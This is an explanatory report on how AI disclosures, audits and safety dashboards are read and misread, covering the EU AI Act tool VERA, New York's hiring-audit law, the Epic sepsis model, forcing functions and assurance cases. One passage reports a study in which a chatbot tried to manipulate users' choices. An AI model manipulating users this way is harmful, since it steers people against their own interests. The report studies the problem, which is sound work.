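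The requirements in VERA come from COMPL-AI, which ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI developed to connect the Act's principles to benchmarks. Quériaux and colleagues note that COMPL-AI is not one of the Act's official standards, and that its developers say it is not official auditing software for legal compliance. Quériaux and colleagues also describe VERA's scores as technical proxies, not legal conclusions.

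The scores can still be useful evidence. The Act specifies what a high-risk system's technical file must contain, but not how to produce it. Unlike a hand-written model card, every VERA export identifies its test run, so a reader can check where a filed score came from.

A traceable number may still measure the wrong thing. VERA recorded that testing Llama 3.1 8B used 0.0169 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model's energy consumption, but VERA's figure covers only the evaluation, not the training. Although Quériaux and colleagues explain the difference, someone filling in a field for energy use could easily enter the figure anyway.

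VERA does require human judgment for some of the requirements that benchmarks can't score. Named reviewers assess explainability and corrigibility (whether people can correct the system) against set criteria. Three others need only a written declaration. VERA labels both kinds of result as attestations so that nobody mistakes them for measurements, but a declaration can be as uninformative as the "None" in NVIDIA's model card.

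### What New York employers must publish

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year and to post a summary of the results online. Employers must also tell candidates that they use such a tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, as in the shortlist that scored 0.70. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

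The median may be far from the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 48/52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 15 men and five women, the impact ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33. The published figure of 0.92 would be correct, but it would be based on a cut-off the employer never uses.

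Employers that use the same vendor's tool can also pool their data. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, so the women's selection rate is 0.60 times the men's. If it selects 450 of 900 men and 432 of 900 women at the other employers, the pooled ratio for all of them is 0.92. Applicants to the first employer would see the more reassuring 0.92, which mostly reflects results at other companies.

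*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, notes that the city's rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. It also notes that auditors may exclude some historical data if they disclose the choice.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states that Local Law 144 "does not require any specific actions" after an audit, even if the tool has a disparate impact. The employer decides how to respond, although federal discrimination law still applies, and a ratio below 0.80 can attract attention under it.

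### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers also contacted the employers to find anything the students had missed. Together, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

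Employers with no audit may still have complied with the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides whether its own use meets this test, so two employers in the same city can use the same tool and only one may have to audit it. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

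Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The employer might not use a tool the law covers, might not know about the law, might consider its tool exempt, or might be hiding the results.

The exemption also depends on employers knowing how much their staff rely on a tool. Automation bias could lead recruiters to give a score more weight than an interview, even when their company sincerely believes they don't.

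Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.80, the rule-of-thumb minimum. Wright and colleagues could not establish why, but they suspect that employers publish mainly favourable results. In a related study by Groves and colleagues (2024), auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that minimum. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

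The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The 386 ratios came from 13 different reports, because some employers had published the same one. A tool can have 29 ratios above 0.80 and one below it, so the nine low ratios could come from one tool or from nine. Auditors also left out 20 percent of ratios because the groups were too small, as the rules allow. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups, so the reports provide the least information about some of the people most exposed to discrimination.

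Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad result private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not complying at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a federal discrimination case can cost far more, and publishing a low ratio could provide evidence for one. Wright and colleagues suggest that a minimum ratio might give employers a reason to fix their tools, though employers could also game it.

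### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller later audited how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results, which the Comptroller published in December 2025. The city department had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

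According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller found that the department had checked the audits without using its own enforcement workbook or consulting experts at the city's technology office.

Enforcement of the law depends on complaints, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Candidates would also struggle to know when to complain, because they cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law.

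The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It said it would train staff, write procedures for handling complaints, and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could reveal how much weight recruiters give a score, which published ratios cannot measure.

### The Epic sepsis model

Before the US government required AI disclosures, hospitals had seen how misleading a developer's figures can be. Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that estimated a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

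Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. They also examined what would happen if the model alerted staff at a score within Epic's recommended range.

| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

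Epic's sepsis model missed 67 percent of cases, and 88 percent of its alerts were false. An alert raised the chance of sepsis from about 7 percent to 12 percent, so it was somewhat informative, but far less so than a hospital might have expected from Epic's figures. Epic objected that the study did not reflect the adjustments a hospital should make before using the model.

Epic's figures may have been right, because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic's definition relied partly on when doctors began treatment, and the model also used information about treatment, such as orders for antibiotics. It could therefore score well by recognising cases that doctors already suspected, when a warning was no longer much use.

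A later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues (2024) showed how much the timing of predictions affects the model's measured accuracy. Using predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87 percent of the time. This fell to 62 percent when the researchers counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. A developer could truthfully publish the 87 percent figure even though a hospital that wanted early warnings would need the 53 percent one.

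Epic overhauled the model in 2022, changing the definition of sepsis and the information the model used. It also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before relying on it. The Michigan results therefore do not describe the current version. Local training may improve accuracy, but it leaves hospitals running somewhat different models, so a single figure from Epic is less informative about each hospital's version.

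### A disclosure rule and its repeal

In 2024, the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) adopted a rule that would have given hospitals more information about such models. The rule revised the requirements for software that supports clinical decisions, and the new disclosures became compulsory in January 2025 (ONC, 2024). ONC certifies health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so the certificate works as a purchasing rule.

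One rule required developers that supplied a predictive tool with certified software to show users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these covered, including who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, the data behind it, and how the developer had validated it. The rule also required developers to manage the tool's risks, but it set no minimum accuracy, and a hospital could switch a tool on without anyone reading the attributes.

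ONC's HTI-5 final rule drops the AI disclosures, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that the final rule, issued in October 2026, removed only 14.

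Most of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) takes effect on 27 December 2026, and the rest on 1 January 2027. Developers can still publish the same information voluntarily, and hospitals can demand it in their contracts. A large hospital group may have enough bargaining power to get it, but a small rural hospital may not.

When ONC proposed the repeal, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The disclosures had been mandatory for only about a year, which was little time to show a benefit to patients, especially since the rule did not require hospitals to use the information. Lack of evidence is a reasonable argument against an expensive rule, but it does not show that the disclosures were useless.

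### How many hospitals run their own tests

A hospital can learn more about a model by testing it on its own patients. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65 percent used predictive models, and the University of Minnesota reports that 61 percent of those hospitals tested them for accuracy and 44 percent tested them for bias.

In a newer analysis from ONC, 82 percent of hospitals tested for accuracy in 2024 and 74 percent tested for bias. These figures include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. The shares that tested most or all of them are much closer to the figures from Nong and colleagues, so the improvement may be smaller than it appears.

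| Share of hospitals with predictive models that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of them for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Most or all for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Any of them for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Most or all for bias | 44% | 57% |

Bias testing became more thorough, but the share of hospitals doing any barely changed. Hospitals answered the 2024 survey between April and September, before the disclosure rule took effect, so the disclosures can't explain the improvement, though preparation for the rule might have contributed.

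The survey shows that hospitals say they test, but not how well they test or whether a bad result ever stops them from using a model. Only about half of the hospitals responded. One person answered for each hospital, usually the chief information officer, and 21 percent of those at hospitals with models did not know whether anyone had tested for bias.

In 74 percent of the hospitals, several groups or people were accountable for evaluating models, and about a quarter named four. Sharing the work may help if each checks something different, but each may also assume that another has checked.

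Hospitals that depend on suppliers' figures seem less likely to check them. According to MedTech Dive, about 79 percent of the hospitals with models got at least some from their health record supplier, and those that built their own were more likely to test locally. The repeal may matter most to hospitals that buy their models and lack the staff to test them. These hospitals could have used the source attributes to see whether the developer had tested the model on similar patients, although this could not have replaced a local test.

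### Building capacity or rewarding paperwork

Supporters of mandatory disclosure argue that it forces organisations to learn how to evaluate AI, even if the first reports are poor. Wright and colleagues cite a version of this argument from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst. Wright and colleagues think Local Law 144 is most likely to help by making employers pause, measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it no longer used such tools for jobs in New York City. Disclosure also gives journalists, researchers and regulators something to check.

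Critics reply that companies will meet the requirement in whatever way disrupts them least. The Knight essay cites Kenneth Bamberger's argument that a company's routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants, which can lead to decoupling. The essay predicts that current rules will produce technical exercises that suit large companies but do too little to reduce harm. Others, including Coglianese and Crum (2025), think leaving the work to companies is the only realistic option because governments lack the expertise and resources to do it.

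New York's law required employers to post their audits, which allowed the Comptroller to find 17 potential problems where the city had found one. If the audits had been private, there might have been no review after the city's. But the law also gave employers an easy way to avoid the requirement and a reason to hide bad results. Many of the ratios it produced were good, but they didn't show whether employers discriminated less.

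The Epic case supports outside checking more than disclosure alone. Epic had already given hospitals performance figures, which did not reveal the problem. Researchers found it because they had patient records, the model's scores and the skill to compare them. Better disclosure of how Epic defined sepsis could have helped other hospitals ask the right question sooner, but only if someone there understood why the definition mattered.

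The EU's rules for high-risk systems have no track record yet, but they avoid one of New York's weaknesses. A New York employer that considers itself exempt need not publish anything. Under the EU rules, a provider that decides its system in a listed area, such as employment, is not high-risk must document its reasons, which the authorities can request, and register the system in an EU database. The provider can still make a self-serving judgment, but it leaves a record that an outsider can find and challenge.

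None of the three cases shows that disclosure made deployers check less, because nobody measured how carefully they had checked before. Researchers could use the US repeal to find out, by comparing local testing before and after it at hospitals that buy their models and hospitals that build their own. If disclosure had encouraged testing, testing should fall more at the hospitals that buy, but if disclosure had been replacing real checks, testing there should rise.

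## Designs that make a summary harder to misread

Disclosure rules can give deployers an accurate score, but deployers may still misread it. Designers can make this less likely by changing the display, and organisations can help by changing what people do before and after they look at it.

### Changes to the display

Five changes already exist in working dashboards. Researchers have not tested any of them on a decision to deploy.

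| Change | Failure it targets | Where it exists | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing gaps in the tests | Treating an untested risk as a low one | VERA | People counted tests less accurately than in the raw files |
| Marking substitute measurements | Mistaking a rough check for the real test | VERA | None |
| Opening a score down to the model's answers | Misunderstanding what the score measures | VERA | People found an answer about as often as in the raw files |
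| Switching between average and worst case | Missing rare but serious failures | Systemic Risk Index | Users' opinions |
| Giving uncertainty ranges | Reading meaning into small differences | VERA | People read scores and ranges slightly more accurately |

VERA's results table lists failed requirements first, then those that rest on substitute checks, then untested ones, and finally passes. An untested risk therefore has a visible row, which might prevent some omission errors. But VERA can list an untested risk only if the framework it follows includes that risk. A lender worried about unequal loan advice needs a row for that risk even if no benchmark covers it. The lender's staff could write their own list of risks, then enter the available tests beside each one, leaving blanks where there are none. This would take people who know the product some hours.

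The mark for substitute measurements takes almost no effort to add. Quériaux and colleagues introduced it after a reviewer mistook a substitute for the real test. It now also appears in the documents VERA exports, but still not on the main gauge.

When a reviewer opens a score in VERA, they see the tests behind it, the result of each, and one of the model's answers. One answer is little evidence, because if a model failed 6 of 150 prompts, a randomly chosen answer would show a failure only 4 percent of the time. Showing the worst answers first would be more informative, though reviewers would have to read harmful material. They might also discount what they read, as the nursing students did when their notes contradicted the prediction.

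Fifteen of the 21 people who tried the Systemic Risk Index told Emmerson and colleagues that it encouraged them to test other settings. But when readers can change the settings, two managers can bring different figures for the same model to the same meeting. Dashboard experts interviewed by Dhanoa and colleagues similarly worried that personalised views would weaken people's shared understanding of the data. Printing the average and the worst case side by side avoids this problem and lets readers see both without having to find a switch.

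Uncertainty ranges are the easiest of these changes to get wrong. An attack success rate of 2 percent on 400 requests has a 95 percent range of about 1 to 4 percent, so a rival at 3 percent may be no worse. VERA calculates such ranges by resampling the answers, but it reduces each benchmark to a pass or a fail, so resampling usually gives the same result. Of the 20 scores Quériaux and colleagues published, 17 had a range of zero width, which a reader could easily mistake for certainty.

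A correct sampling range still leaves out other sources of error. For a rate near 25 percent on 400 requests, the range would be about 8 points wide, but rewording the judge's instructions moved DeepSeek V3's rate by 24 points. Including this effect in the range would require several judges or several wordings of the instructions, each of which would add to the cost of marking.

An easy change is to word a success rate as a failure rate. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told participants in a medical task either how accurate an AI's recommendations were or how likely they were to be wrong. Emphasising the risk of error did more to protect participants' decisions from the AI's mistakes. A dashboard could replace "refuses 98 percent of harmful requests" with "carries out 2 percent of harmful requests", though this might also put some readers off reliable systems.

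### Judging before seeing the score

A person who sees advice first may start from its conclusion and look only for reasons to agree. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested a remedy on trainee teachers, who read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's recommendations, and another saw the recommendations first. Half of the recommendations were misleading.

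When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times higher in the group that judged first. That would raise a success rate of 40 percent to 56 percent. When the advice was good, this group did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance. Yan did not design the experiment to show that the two groups did equally well with good advice, so the loss may be real.

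Other evidence suggests that the loss occurs in some tasks. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In one, people saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. They followed it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

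An approver could use the same order by writing down, before opening the dashboard, the main risks of the proposed use, the evidence they expect for each, and their estimate of the chance of serious harm. This takes minutes, and after a few years the organisation could check whether the estimates were calibrated. The protection may be weaker than in Yan's experiment, because the trainee teachers could see the whole case, while an approver who has not seen any test results would have less evidence to judge from.

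### A pass mark set in advance

A manager who has promised a launch date can find a reason to accept almost any score. Setting the pass mark before the test makes that harder. But someone could still keep the pass mark and change the test, so this works only if the team also decides in advance on the benchmark, the judge and its instructions, the aggregation rule, and what happens if the system fails.

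The pass mark also has to allow for chance. Suppose a bank wants to be 95 percent confident that a chatbot would carry out fewer than 2 percent of harmful requests like those in a 400-item test. Eight failures would be exactly 2 percent, but a model whose true rate is 2 percent gets eight or fewer more than half the time. The bank should accept at most three failures, because such a model would do that well only about 4 percent of the time. This stricter rule will reject some models that are good enough, and the bank can reduce that only by running more tests.

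VERA partly meets this requirement. In its first version, settling any dispute over a weight meant changing the program and issuing a new release. Quériaux and colleagues then moved the weights and colour thresholds into files that reviewers can compare and link to a particular test run. If someone lowers a threshold after a bad result, the change leaves a record.

Neither Yan nor Kokje and colleagues tested a pass mark, so the case for using one rests on reasoning. A team that wants to launch can set the mark low from the start, so someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should approve it.

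### Interfaces that force reflection

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept a machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, identified the ingredient richest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. The three designs required people to request the AI's suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

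| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, and people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people also rejected more good advice. Based on the averages in the table, their accuracy when the AI was right must have fallen from about 72 to 67 percent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes the result as less reliance on both wrong and right predictions.

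Forced reflection gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right, so its value depends on how often the advice is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If both kinds are equally harmful, forced reflection is worthwhile only when more than 21 percent (5/24) of the advice is wrong. If 10 percent of systems marked green would fail, it is worthwhile when approving a bad system does at least 2.4 times as much harm as delaying a sound one. Few approvers would find that condition hard to meet if the effects were the same for deployment decisions, but nobody knows whether they are.

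People found the forced designs more complex, rating their complexity 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for the simpler designs. They also trusted and liked the forced designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, the people who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. An organisation that chooses its dashboard by a satisfaction survey may therefore pick the one that protects its managers least. The forced designs also had a larger benefit for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may not be the ones who need it most.

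Later experiments suggest that the kind of question matters more than the amount of effort. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task more demanding. Asking what would happen if a step changed, or asking both questions, worked less well. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if question was more helpful.

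*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings on 150 people whose chatbot tried to manipulate their choices. People who saw no warning followed its recommendations 72 percent of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 54 percent. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63 percent, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. The experiment therefore doesn't show that writing a response helped or did harm.

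Constant prompts may also lose their effect. Srinivasan and Thomason gave doctors and laypeople reasons why the AI might be wrong. These reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent when they appeared only at moments of high trust, and helped less when they appeared every time. A ten-second pause when trust was high also helped in the one task where they tried it. They could not reliably infer trust from people's behaviour, so users of a dashboard would have to report it.

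Some forcing tools do not help. AHRQ PSNet's *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (2019) summarises a randomised trial in which a debiasing exercise did not improve doctors' diagnoses, although the doctors believed it worked. *Who Does What* cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse. For an approval meeting, the best-supported forcing tool is probably one pointed question to a manager who is confident and about to approve, such as "What would have to be true for this score to apply to our customers?"

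### Testing when no benchmark fits

All these remedies assume that a relevant score exists. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) considers a Norwegian public agency that wants to run a language model on its own computers to guide people through public services. Norwegian test collections contain little on safety, and a multilingual safety benchmark covering 12 languages excludes Norwegian. The agency can still find out which of two candidate models does better on its own concerns.

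Their free software, SimpleAudit, works from scenarios that the agency writes. One model plays a member of the public and talks to the candidate for a few turns. A judge model then marks the conversation from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. The score for N scenarios is

Score = 100 × (sum of the marks) / (4N)

The software also reports the critical rate, which is the share of scenarios marked 0. A model that gets 2 on every scenario and one that gets 4 on half and 0 on the rest both score 50, but the first has a critical rate of 0 percent and the second has a critical rate of 50 percent. The agency repeats the test ten times for each candidate, with everything else the same.

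Gautam and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with, so they checked the method on models deliberately altered to remove their refusals. With suitable judges, a normal model outscored its altered version in 89 to 100 percent of paired runs. The choice of candidate explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of judge or of the model playing the public, though both of those also mattered. The smallest judge passed or played down 44 percent of the serious failures that a much stronger judge had found, compared with about 10 percent for the larger local judges. A very strong model in the role of the public made every candidate fail, which hid the differences between them.

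Gautam and colleagues report that a single run typically lies 8.3 points from the ten-run average, while the average of nine runs lies only 0.9 points from it. The second figure understates the error because the nine runs are included in the ten-run average. If the runs are independent, the average of a fresh set of ten would typically miss the true average by nearly 3 points, so an agency should ignore gaps smaller than that.

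They then compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Borealis score | Borealis' lead over Gemma | Difference in critical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | +0.8 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 27.9 | +14.2 | −23.9 |
| 12 | 42.3 | +7.0 | −4.7 |
| 27 | 43.7 | +6.0 | −7.5 |

Borealis did better than Gemma at every size, though its lead at the smallest size could be due to chance. But it had more critical failures than Gemma on the language scenarios at three of the four sizes. Even the best candidate failed critically in 15.3 percent of scenarios. An agency that only asked which model was safer would still choose it, but a limit of 5 percent set in advance would rule out both.

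The runs require a modest amount of computing. An average run in the validation used about 422,000 tokens (word fragments), so ten runs on each of two models take about 8.4 million. Writing good scenarios is harder, because a careless set produces precise measurements of the wrong things. Gautam and colleagues say that the scores don't certify a model as safe, and they did not test whether officials make better decisions using the scores.

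### An assurance case for a small clinic

An assurance case is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its author has to explain how each piece of evidence supports that claim, which is meant to counter managers' habit of applying an accurate score to risks the tests didn't cover.

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot that can only book appointments and give opening hours. The clinic's main claim is that the chatbot is acceptably safe for this job. Its argument is that such a limited tool could seriously harm a patient mainly by mishandling an emergency, giving medical advice, or losing a booking.

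| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It sends emergencies to the phone line | It redirected all 200 messages that nurses wrote | Patients may describe symptoms differently |
| It gives no medical advice | It declined 298 of 300 requests, and all 300 after a fix | The fix may fail on new wording |
| It books correctly | Receptionists checked every booking for two weeks | Those weeks were quiet |

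The first row shows 200 successes in 200 tests, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5 percent. If 400 patients a year describe emergencies to the chatbot, it could miss six of them. The test alone can't support the claim, so the clinic also shows the emergency number above every chat and has a receptionist read new messages each hour. A public safety score would help little here because it measures answers to harmful requests, and the clinic's patients mostly make harmless ones.

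Writing such a case takes days of skilled work, and a long one can hide a weak argument. The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. The year before the fire, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case meant to find such dangers.

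Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case became a "tickbox" exercise to document what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", yet presented the work as complete. The defence ministry's team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not stop BAE from doing this. The safety case format allowed BAE to record every unresolved hazard, but nobody with authority insisted on resolving them.

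The Nimrod Review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand, and written by the people who operate the equipment. For an AI system used in a clinic, that would mean the clinic's staff write the case and someone else is paid to look for flaws in it.

### Surgical checklists before and after a mandate

The history of the surgical checklist shows how much can depend on how an organisation adopts a tool. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the introduction of a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Teams paused at three points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covers 101 hospitals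 in a province that had made hospitals report publicly on their checklist use.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |

The checklist may still have had some effect in Ontario. The data are compatible with a fall of up to 20 percent in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving seen in the eight hospitals.

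One explanation is that Ontario had less room to improve. In the four richer hospitals of the first study, the death rate fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could be due to chance. Neither study had a control group, so other changes may also have contributed to the first result.

Another explanation is that Ontario's teams did not really use the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations, but Leape (2014, *The Checklist Conundrum*) argued that many had probably ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The eight hospitals had local leaders, training and observers, who recorded whether teams carried out six safety steps. The share of operations in which teams completed all six rose from 34 to 57 percent. Ontario's public reports counted completed checklists, a target that is much easier to meet.

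A later programme in South Carolina fits this explanation. Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative*, found that the death rate after surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 percent in the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, but did not fall elsewhere in the state. Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme may be better run in other ways, so the checklist may not explain the whole drop.

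A law that required every deployer to consult a safety dashboard would probably produce a reporting rate like Ontario's, with a screenshot in almost every file. The regulator would learn little from counting screenshots. It could instead sample approvals and check whether anyone had asked for a missing test, delayed a launch or rejected a system because of what the dashboard showed. Organisations could stage some of this too, but that would take more effort than saving a screenshot.

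The regulator could also introduce the requirement in stages, drawing lots to decide the order in which organisations start. Before the rule applied to everyone, the regulator could compare organisations that had started with those still waiting, to see whether the dashboard changed decisions or reduced incidents.
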